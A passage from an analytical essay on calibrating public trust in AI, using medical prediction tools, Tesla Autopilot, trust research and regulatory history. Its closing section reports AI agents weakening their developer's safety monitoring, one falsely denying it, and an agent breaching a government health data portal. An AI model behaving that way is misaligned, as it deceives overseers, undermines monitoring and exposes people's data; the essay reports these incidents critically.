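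The other entries show when the error rates may not apply. A patient with cataracts should trust a negative result less than other patients do. A rural clinic with a different camera has no direct evidence of how often the program would be wrong there. The number of people tested also limits the precision of these rates. With 500 cases among the 5,000 patients, the true number of missed cases per hundred is probably between 7 and 13, and the box should include that range.

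The entry for the alternative gives readers a comparison, which the ranges in van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment lacked. But the designer has to choose that comparison carefully. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 people in which adding the words "very low risk" and a comparison with road deaths made people more willing to be vaccinated. Comparing a risk with road deaths makes it look small without helping people decide. The error rate of whoever would otherwise read the photograph is useful because that reading is the patient's actual alternative.

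### Chatbots and people who do not read boxes

A facts box is much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's reliability varies with the task. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of cooking questions, 85% of tax questions and 60% of questions about combining medicines, and that these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of what people ask. Its overall accuracy is about 92%. Someone who relied on that figure when asking about combining medicines would overestimate the chatbot's accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

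Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a request to a chatbot leads to harm, since people can ask about anything and the answers vary. They recommend instead showing users where harm is likely to arise. They are right about requests with no clear correct answer, such as a conversation about loneliness. But testers could ask a chatbot several hundred typical tax questions and have accountants mark the answers. A company could publish a separate box for each of the most common uses and list the uses that nobody has tested. A good score on tax questions might still lead people to trust the chatbot's advice on pensions.

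New versions are another problem. If a careful medical test takes a year and the developer replaces the model every few months, the box will describe a product that people can no longer use. Testers can quickly repeat a fixed set of questions on each new version, but developers may learn to do well on those questions in particular. A box should therefore expire when the model changes, unless someone has repeated the test. (Who should produce and check the figures is a question of public oversight.)

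Developers already have a voluntary format for this kind of information, called a model card. But Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in. A simple badge of approval would be easier to produce, but it works much like a benefit message. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which certification raised people's trust before they used a system and made them less vigilant.

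The most practical objection to facts boxes is that few people would read them. Most participants in the experiment with source links never clicked one, and a table of error rates is less inviting than a link. Non-prescription drugs in the United States carry a standard facts label, and *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) found that it communicates poorly when people have to combine several pieces of information and is poorly suited to older people and people who have trouble reading. Trials of facts boxes put the box in front of each participant, so they measure its effect on people who look at it but not how many people would look.

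If one person in ten read about the four systems and the rest learned nothing, average resolution would rise from 0 to only 0.025, a tenth of the gain among readers. An advertisement that everyone watched would have a much larger effect on average trust. But a box can affect people who never read it. A hospital's purchasing team might read one box and choose a program for thousands of patients, and a journalist or doctor might pass on its most important figure. When someone asks about combining medicines, a chatbot could also show one relevant line from the box that takes a few seconds to read.

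## What happened with systems promoted by their benefits

Three of the five examples that did best in the Morning Consult poll were medical systems, and researchers have published enough about them to fill in much of a facts box for each.

### Two systems that predict sepsis

The poll's sepsis example, in Scribner's wording, was a Johns Hopkins system that cut deaths by about 20% by flagging warning signs hours in advance. The system, called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), reads patients' electronic records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. The 20% figure comes from a 2022 study of five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower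 (18.7% in relative terms), after adjustment for how ill the patients were. That works out to death rates of roughly 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, so the study compared prompt responses to an alert with slow or absent ones. It had no group of patients treated without the system. It also left out patients whose sepsis TREWS missed and patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert came. The share of all sepsis deaths that TREWS prevents could be well below 18.7%.

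Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly, either. A doctor may confirm an alert sooner when the symptoms clearly fit sepsis, and those patients may be easier to treat. A short-staffed ward may be slow to answer alerts and to provide other care. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reviews this evidence, warns that such differences could explain part of the result. The finding is still encouraging because early treatment of sepsis is known to save lives. In a companion study, Henry and colleagues (2022) reported that TREWS flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases and that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts.

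Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so in every 1,000 hospitalisations the model would catch about 23 of 70 cases and raise nearly 160 false alarms.

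The Michigan researchers also measured how well the model's risk scores separate patients with sepsis from patients without it. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure of resolution that Steyvers and colleagues used for chatbot answers. The model scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, but false alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

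| | TREWS | Epic, first version | Epic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tested | Five hospitals | University of Michigan | Four health systems |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 82% | 33% | 60% (the researchers set the alert level to reach this) |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | Not comparable (clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated) | 12% | 13% to 26% |
| AUC | Not given in these studies | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
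| Deaths | 18.7% lower with prompt confirmation | Not measured | Not measured |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the studies covered different patients. The second version's results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count.

Suppose someone hears the Johns Hopkins story and expects AI to catch 82 of every 100 sepsis cases. That is about right for TREWS. But if their hospital uses Epic's first version and it performs as it did in Michigan, it will catch only 33, so their trust is 49 points too high. Now suppose someone else has read only about the Michigan test and concludes that AI catches a third of sepsis cases. Like the first person, they haven't learned to tell the systems apart, and they trust TREWS 49 points too little.

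The claim about deaths transfers even less well. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, lowering the risk of death by 3.3 percentage points would mean 33 fewer deaths. A model that flags 33% of cases would flag 330 of these patients, and a flag helps only if someone responds. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. At that rate, about 43 of the 1,000 patients would get a response. If their risk fell by the same 3.3 points, there would be one or two fewer deaths instead of 33. This rough calculation combines figures from different hospitals, but it shows how much the benefit depends on staff as well as software.

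A story about "Epic's sepsis model" would also be ambiguous. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Performance also varied between hospitals, and Wong and colleagues advise each one to test the model on its own patients. The performance of TREWS may vary between hospitals too. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (2022), Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues describe how the patients, the available measurements and the definition of the outcome all caused difficulties when they moved TREWScore, a forerunner of TREWS, to another setting.

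### The veterans' suicide-risk tool

REACH VET, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tool in the poll, ranks VA patients each month by their estimated risk of suicide and flags the top 0.1%. Staff then review these patients' care and contact them. The claimed total of more than 130,000 veterans flagged since 2017 therefore depends mostly on the cut-off the VA chose and how long the program has run. A program that picked 0.1% of patients at random each month would have flagged even more people, because it would seldom have picked the same person twice.

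REACH VET predicts suicide much better than chance, but it misses nearly all suicides. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the model to records from five months of 2018. It flagged an average of 6,276 patients a month, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days, about 19 times the rate among other patients. But 179 VA patients died by suicide in an average month, so the model had not flagged about 98% of those who died. It did better on a broader outcome, which included suicide attempts and occurred in about 5% of flagged patients.

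Nearly every flag is thus a false alarm if it is read as a prediction of suicide within a month. So few patients die by suicide in any month that even a model that caught every case would have been wrong about 97% of the people it flagged, if it flagged this many. These false alarms matter less than they would for a cancer test, because a flag usually leads to a review of the patient's care and a call from a clinician.

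The poll's example also said that the tool helped connect veterans to care, and there is good evidence for that. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared flagged patients with patients just below the cut-off, and both with similar groups from before the program began. Flagged patients completed more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions, were more likely to receive a new safety plan and had 5% fewer documented suicide attempts. However, in December 2018, staff made contact with only 4,020 of 6,624 flagged patients, or about 61%.

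Nobody has shown that REACH VET reduces deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the program and suicide or deaths from all causes. Estimated suicide risk was 25% higher after one year and 8% lower after two, but neither estimate was distinguishable from no effect. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference, so the program may still prevent some deaths.

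When the VA launched REACH VET in 2017, VA Secretary David Shulkin said the program "is saving lives", years before anyone had published data on deaths. The VA later made a more modest claim to Congress, that the tool improves outpatient care and reduces suicide attempts, and the evaluation by McCarthy and colleagues supports that claim.

An average can also hide who benefits. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) describes an investigation that found the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which one in three women veterans reports to a VA provider. In 2025 the VA introduced a new version that includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention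 to complex patients* reports that this version identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. All the studies of deaths concern the old version, which flagged most of the 130,000 veterans.

### The pancreatic cancer detector

Researchers tested the Mayo Clinic tool, called REDMOD, on old scans of people who had since been diagnosed with cancer, to check whether it could have detected the disease when the scans were taken. No patient learned of their cancer early, although the poll's wording, that the tool "spotted" cancer up to three years before diagnosis, suggests that patients did. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) describes REDMOD as a research tool that American regulators have not approved for use on patients.

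The result is impressive as research. REDMOD flagged 73% of the cancers, while two radiologists found 38.9% on the same scans. The typical scan came about 16 months before diagnosis. Three years is the far end of the range, and AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer* reports that only a quarter of the cancers were diagnosed more than two years after the scan. The comparison somewhat favours the program because radiologists had originally read all of these scans as normal, so the test left out the cancers that radiologists do notice.

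REDMOD's weak point is false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 19% of the people who did not develop cancer, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. The Mayo Clinic press release includes the 73% figure but not this one.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the cancer is rarer. In the study, 219 of 1,462 patients, or 15%, later had pancreatic cancer. At that rate, about two in five of the people REDMOD flags would have the disease. Mayo Clinic's researchers want to use REDMOD on people at raised risk, such as those who have recently developed diabetes. If 1% of a group of 1,000 such people had the cancer, REDMOD would flag about seven of the ten people with it and 187 people without it, so one flagged person in 27 would have the disease. If it screened 100,000 people of whom 100 had the cancer, it would raise nearly 19,000 false alarms.

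Those people would need further scans, and some would need a biopsy of the pancreas. Doctors have no agreed procedure for following up such a flag. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the main American advisory panel on screening already recommends against checking people without symptoms or special risk factors for pancreatic cancer, partly because false alarms cause harm. Mayo Clinic has designed a trial that will measure false alarms and patients' outcomes in practice. Until the trial has results, nobody will know whether REDMOD helps patients live longer.

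### How success stories are selected

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model, the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. An advertiser could accurately quote the highest figure and a critic the lowest, giving completely different impressions of the same product.

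Chance can also produce success stories. Suppose 40 hospitals each test an alert that has no effect on deaths. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one of them will find a significant reduction in deaths by luck. If only that hospital issues a press release, the public will hear about one success and none of the 39 failures.

Published evaluations are a better guide than press releases, but they are selective too. The weakness of Epic's first model became widely known because researchers at a university hospital tested it three years after its release. Many systems are never tested this way, and the tests often don't measure what matters to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts, and only three measured what happened in real care rather than accuracy alone. One of these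 was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the other patients.

### The name "Autopilot"

Evidence on driver assistance comes closer to showing how people behave after hearing a success story, which these medical records do not cover. Researchers have studied what people believe about these systems, and investigators have studied how drivers use them. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

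In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. It told them only the systems' names, not the makes of car. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. More people also thought it would be safe to text or read a book with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3% for the others.

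One of the other names was "Super Cruise", which belonged to a Cadillac system designed for hands-free driving on certain motorways. It used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Autopilot required hands on the wheel. People who knew only the names were therefore more likely to think hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. This is worse than having no resolution, because they put more trust in the system that did not allow hands-free driving.

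Names are only part of the explanation. When the IIHS surveyed regular users in 2022, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a less ambitious name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that experience may influence them more than the name does. People who want a self-driving car may also choose one that seems to drive itself.

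Tesla's promotion also included a 2016 video of one of its cars driving through California, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The video showed only the successful run. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla's director of Autopilot software had testified under oath that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, that drivers had to intervene during practice runs, and that a test car hit a fence while trying to park itself.

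### Tesla's crash figures

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, one for every 993,000 miles driven in Teslas without it, and one for every 702,000 miles driven in the United States as a whole. Taken at face value, these figures mean Autopilot is about nine times as safe as the average car.

But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are much rarer per mile than on city streets. Suppose drivers average one crash per 5 million miles on motorways and one per million on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 25% of other miles are on motorways, Autopilot will average one crash per 4.2 million miles and ordinary driving one per 1.25 million. Autopilot will look more than three times as safe, although it makes no difference on either kind of road.

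Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners differ from the average driver. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, estimated in 2023 that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other driving in Teslas disappeared after he adjusted for road type and driver age. Tesla has since published figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that separate motorways from other roads. This partly addresses the problem, but the figures still don't account for differences between cars and between drivers.

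Other evidence suggests that the benefit depends on the type of assistance. The IIHS credits automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is near, with roughly halving the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead. In 2024, it found little evidence that BMW and Nissan systems that continuously control steering and speed prevented crashes. Someone who heard that "driver assistance makes cars safer" would be right to believe it of automatic braking but perhaps wrong to believe it of these systems.

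### What regulators found

In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, published a review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. The agency excluded about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Misuse of the system apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

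NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot in many conditions but had only weak checks on whether they were paying attention. It also said the name might lead drivers to think the system was more capable than it was. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, but crashes continued in cars that had received the update, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry in 2024.

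These counts show that many drivers were not watching the road when they needed to be. NHTSA was looking for patterns among crashes and did not compare crash rates, so the counts do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Other systems also had weak checks. In March 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 systems from various carmakers and judged 11 of them poor.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of deceiving customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a claim that the car could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. It could have suspended Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, but first gave the company time to change its advertising. In February 2026 it announced that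 Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market cars in California, so the department did not suspend the licence. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

### Whether promotion caused the reliance

Tesla objected that no customer in the California case had complained of being misled. That is a weak defence of the advertising, because people who have been misled often don't know it. But there is still a gap in the evidence, because the department had to show that the marketing was likely to mislead people, not that it led a particular driver to look away from the road.

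In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, who had a game running on his phone. Federal investigators concluded that the game had probably distracted him and that he had relied on Autopilot too much. Yet he had earlier told his family that the car tended to veer at that spot. It is hard to know how much advertising, months of uneventful driving, boredom or the game contributed to what he did.

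Experiments can separate these causes better than crash records can. In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by an American motoring organisation, introduced 90 people to the same car in two ways. Some heard about a system called "AutonoDrive" and what it could do, and others heard about "DriveAssist" and its limitations. People in the "AutonoDrive" group were more likely to overestimate the system. Similarly, in a simulator study by Körber and colleagues, a trust-promoting introduction led drivers to watch the road less. Both experiments changed several things at once, so neither isolates the effect of a name or of praise. A carmaker could isolate these effects by randomly varying the introduction new owners see and using the cameras already in many cars to measure how long drivers look away from the road.

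## What benefit messages do to public oversight

Investigators could question Tesla's safety claims because the law let them demand crash records and their agencies did not sell cars. Most people who hear good news about AI will never check claims this way, but as voters they help decide how much proof governments demand from companies and from their own departments. If benefit messages raise voters' trust in good and bad systems alike, governments may demand less proof, and people who never saw the messages could be harmed.

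### Well-placed trust

In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust "a stupid aim". Trust can be misplaced, as it was by the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. O'Neill would prefer more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else.

O'Neill complains that pollsters ask for a single answer where a sensible person would give several. A person who is asked whether they trust fishmongers ought to reply, "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, which is what Lee and See call specificity.

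In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that a striking example cannot show whether people in a profession are generally trustworthy. She was mainly criticising newspapers that judge all social workers or auditors by one scandal, but the argument applies equally to 65 success stories about AI. She also rejected popularity as evidence, arguing that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, even if an advertiser says they can't.

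Because other people give trust, an organisation cannot rebuild it directly. It can only be trustworthy and offer evidence that others can use. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop will lose money if its socks are bad, so the offer is a reason to believe they are good. An AI company could similarly agree to pay for losses caused by its product's mistakes, whereas an advertisement gives customers no such claim on the company.

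### Credulous and cynical errors

*In Praise of Skepticism*, by the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022), sorts judgments of governments by whether people trust a government and whether it deserves their trust. Trusting a government that doesn't deserve it is a mistake, and so is distrusting one that does.

| | Deserves trust | Does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Sceptical trust (correct) | Credulous trust (error) |
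| People distrust it | Cynical mistrust (error) | Sceptical mistrust (correct) |

In an article in The Political Quarterly, Norris uses the same scheme but calls the credulous error "compliant trust". Norris thinks people who worry about falling trust usually overlook this error.

The scheme also works for AI systems. In the four-system example, suppose a system deserves trust if it does better than the person working alone, who gets 60% of each task right. At first the person hands over nothing, which is a cynical error for systems A and B and correct for D. After the benefit message they hand over everything, which corrects both cynical errors and creates a credulous one with D. (System C does exactly as well as the person.)

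*Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) draws on surveys of more than 650,000 people over four decades. One analysis compared trust in government with expert ratings of how well each country is governed. In 43 countries with relatively free media, trust was higher where the ratings were better. In 35 countries without free media, trust did not rise with government effectiveness or control of corruption, and people in the more autocratic countries expressed more trust. People in both groups said they trusted governments they believed were competent, honest and impartial, but those beliefs matched the expert ratings better in the countries with freer media.

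Norris offers three possible explanations for this. State propaganda may build trust by praising the government and silencing its critics, people in a dictatorship may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the authorities, and some may prefer strong rulers. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Free media did not guarantee accurate trust either. In open countries with less education, the only significant links between trust and the quality of government were negative, with better government going with lower trust.

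In a 2023 review of *In Praise of Skepticism*, one scholar objected to calling people "credulous" when the state controls everything they can read. The same defence applies to someone who has heard only about AI's successes and believes in them. AI companies do not control the press, and Americans hear a lot of bad news about AI. But often only a product's maker knows its error rate, so even people with free media may hear only one side on that subject.

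### Can people trust AI and still want it checked?

Benefit messages would threaten oversight less if people who came to trust AI stayed alert to its dangers. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) calls this combination vigilant trust and looks for signs of it in a Chinese survey. Interviewers visited 10,294 adults at home between October 2024 and February 2025. The main analysis excludes people who answered "do not know" to important questions, which leaves 6,617.

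Ding and colleagues divided trust into a general readiness to trust automated technology and beliefs that it is competent, well-meaning and principled. People who were generally readier to trust it saw slightly more benefit and slightly more risk in AI. Only the belief that the technology is well-meaning was associated with seeing less risk. People who saw more risk were, if anything, a little more willing to accept AI (a correlation of 0.11).

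The survey shows that trust and worry can exist together, as they seem to for many Americans, but it is weak evidence of vigilance. The correlation between readiness to trust and perceived risk was 0.04, so one accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the other. A link that small could arise because some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Ding and colleagues also did not measure whether people checked AI's answers or how reliable any system was. Only about 12% of the people interviewed had heard of generative AI such as ChatGPT, so few could have based their trust in it on experience.

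Ding and colleagues also suggest that people who believe the government has AI under control may feel safe enough to take more risks with it. That is reasonable if the government checks AI systems well, but if it only appears to, people will have become less cautious without being better protected.

### The cost of too little trust

Worrying about credulous trust can itself do harm. If a medical program would prevent 500 deaths a year and public hostility delays it by two years, 1,000 people die whom it would have saved. Nobody can identify those people, but a patient whom the program misdiagnoses can be identified and may sue, so a regulator risks more blame for approving a bad system than for delaying a good one. Distrust also costs money whenever people keep doing by hand what a machine would do better, and the press doesn't report those losses either.

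Nuclear power shows how large such harms can be. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the lost power. O'Neill gives the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they feared it more than measles.

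Nikolova and Angrisani, who ran the experiment on AI news and other science news, argue in Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* that low trust could feed fears of job losses and of losing control, which could create pressure for hasty or overly strict rules, or even bans. They expect AI to become as hard to ignore as electricity, and think better communication about its progress could bring fears closer to the actual risks.

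The case for benefit messages is stronger than Nikolova and Angrisani suggest. AI systems have improved quickly, so someone who gave up on a chatbot two years ago probably underrates the current one. Under-trust may therefore grow unless people hear good news about AI. Testing every system before telling people about the benefits would also take years, and people would go without the good systems in the meantime.

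But the argument that distrust of AI does harm applies to systems that work, and a benefit message does not show which systems those are. Nikolova and Angrisani give no figures for the lives or income lost to distrust of AI, so nobody can yet weigh those losses against the harm from bad systems that people trusted. They also recommend communicating transparently and setting realistic expectations, which a pure benefit message does not do. In Germany, a useful message would have compared deaths from nuclear power with deaths from coal, which is closer to a facts box than to an advertisement.

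### Fewer demands for proof

Suppose a government department can pay $1 million for an independent test of a program before using it. A serious defect in the program would cost $10 million unless the test found it. An official who puts the chance of a defect at 20% expects the test to save $2 million, and orders it. After seeing a run of success stories about AI, the same official puts the chance at 5%, expects the test to save $500,000, and skips it. The program hasn't changed, and the department won't have the evidence that might have corrected the official's mistake.

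Too much fear would lead the official to order tests that are not worth the money, but each test would at least produce information. If the official banned the system instead, nobody would learn how well it works, so a mistaken judgment about it could go uncorrected as easily as under blind trust.

It is unclear how often good news has this effect. Brodeur and colleagues found at most a small fall in support for regulation after people read a favourable message, and they did not ask how much testing people wanted for a particular system. The danger may be greater among officials and purchasing managers, who hear more from sellers and make decisions that few voters notice.

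### "Trustworthy" as an official label

Governments can blur the difference between trust and trustworthiness in law. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and legislators adopted in 2024, is meant both to control AI's risks and to encourage people to use AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argued in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission's proposal had treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "posing acceptable risks".

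Under the proposal, developers, who want to sell their systems, would mostly decide which risks are acceptable. Outside assessors would check some systems, but developers would pay those assessors and apparently could choose them, so an assessor who wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. The proposal gave citizens no defined role, although the law was meant to win their trust. Laux and colleagues also object to judging a system only once, before it goes on sale, because they think trustworthiness depends on continuing checks of both the system and the institution that uses it.

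They warn that trust can also be manipulated. In a Japanese experiment that they review, more people trusted an AI-assisted care plan if they heard that a human was still involved in the decision. A government could give that assurance even if the human never changed anything, and trust would rise without the decisions getting any better.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the law more favourably, as a division of labour in which a certification mark lets people rely on checks they could not carry out themselves, as they already do with electrical goods. According to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, the adopted Act aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. However, a mark can help people tell good systems from bad ones only if bad systems often fail to get it, and developers assess their own systems for most of the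 high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring.

### One agency to promote and to judge

Nuclear power is a precedent for having one agency both promote a technology and judge its safety. In 1954 Congress gave both jobs to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, the AEC tried to protect the public without setting requirements strict enough to hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

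The AEC kept some of what it knew from the public. In 1964 and 1965 it had scientists update a 1957 estimate of the damage a major reactor accident could do. Reactors had become much larger, and the new estimate was worse. The AEC did not publish the study and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. Daniel Ford's *The cult of the atom*, a hostile account based on the agency's internal papers, describes the AEC as gambling that its scientists would solve the safety problems in time.

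By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) two jobs, promoting the industry and regulating its safety. *Atomic Fission*, by the government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025), describes how a law of October 1974 divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Supporters had good reason to agree, because they gained little from the AEC's safety findings once the public had stopped believing them. The NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight credible, but it is not an impartial judge of its own founding.

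The split did not settle how strict a regulator should be. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new agency. More recently, critics have complained that the NRC is too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

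Many public bodies now have a similar double role with AI. The European Commission drafted the AI Act and also says it wants the public sector to be "a trailblazer for using AI". The Department of Veterans Affairs runs REACH VET, has praised it in public and evaluates it. Honest evaluation is still possible under that arrangement, as the department's own researchers showed when they published the finding that REACH VET had no detectable effect on deaths. But the public was fortunate that they did, and it would have to rely less on luck if a separate body did the evaluation.

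### Asking the public: GM Nation

A government unsure what the public will accept can ask people instead of trying to persuade them. In the summer of 2003, the British government paid for "GM Nation?", a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, and left an independent board to run it. Volunteers and local councils held hundreds of meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

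Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend argued in *Nature* that year that the participants had selected themselves, so their answers were weak evidence of national opinion. In a separate survey of 1,363 people, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues found that concern was widespread but firm opposition less common. A little over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and roughly four in ten did neither.

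The board had expected the objection and also recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the issue. They met twice, two weeks apart, to discuss what they had found out. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine and for poorer countries, but also more worried about the risks. Although 77 people is a small group, this result is hard to reconcile with the deficit model and shows that people can accept evidence of benefits without becoming less cautious.

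Who took part affects the percentages much more than the arguments, since an objection can be sound whoever makes it. For calibration, the timing was a bigger problem, because the organisers asked people for a verdict on GM crops just before there was evidence that could distinguish one crop from another. The debate ended in July 2003, and in October scientists published the results of large field trials. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape, treated with the weedkillers designed for use with them, had less wildlife than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. In 2004 the government rejected the beet and the rape and approved the maize with conditions, though its maker then abandoned it.

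### Where citizens could find evidence in 2026

People who want to judge AI systems for themselves in 2026 have a few sources besides advertisements, including what companies admit. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. ABC News described two later disclosures in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. No benefit message would mention these kinds of failure.

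Published incident counts do not give a failure rate, and they can make a company that reports honestly look worse than one that hides its incidents. Suppose one company has 20 serious incidents and publishes 19, while another has 200 and publishes two. People who judged by the published counts would trust the second company more.

Delayed disclosure does similar damage, because however well people reason, they cannot adjust their trust to failures they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July and August, an Australian who followed the news carefully would have trusted OpenAI's agents as much as if the breach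 had never happened.

Outside reviewers can sometimes see evidence that a company withholds from the public. Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

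Both organisations considered the risk low, but METR's reasons are more useful than that conclusion because they indicate how trust should change. If safeguards keep the risk low, people can go on trusting later models that have the same safeguards, but if limited ability keeps it low, they should become more wary as the models improve. The review is narrow, however, and doesn't help people judge whether a chatbot answers tax questions correctly.

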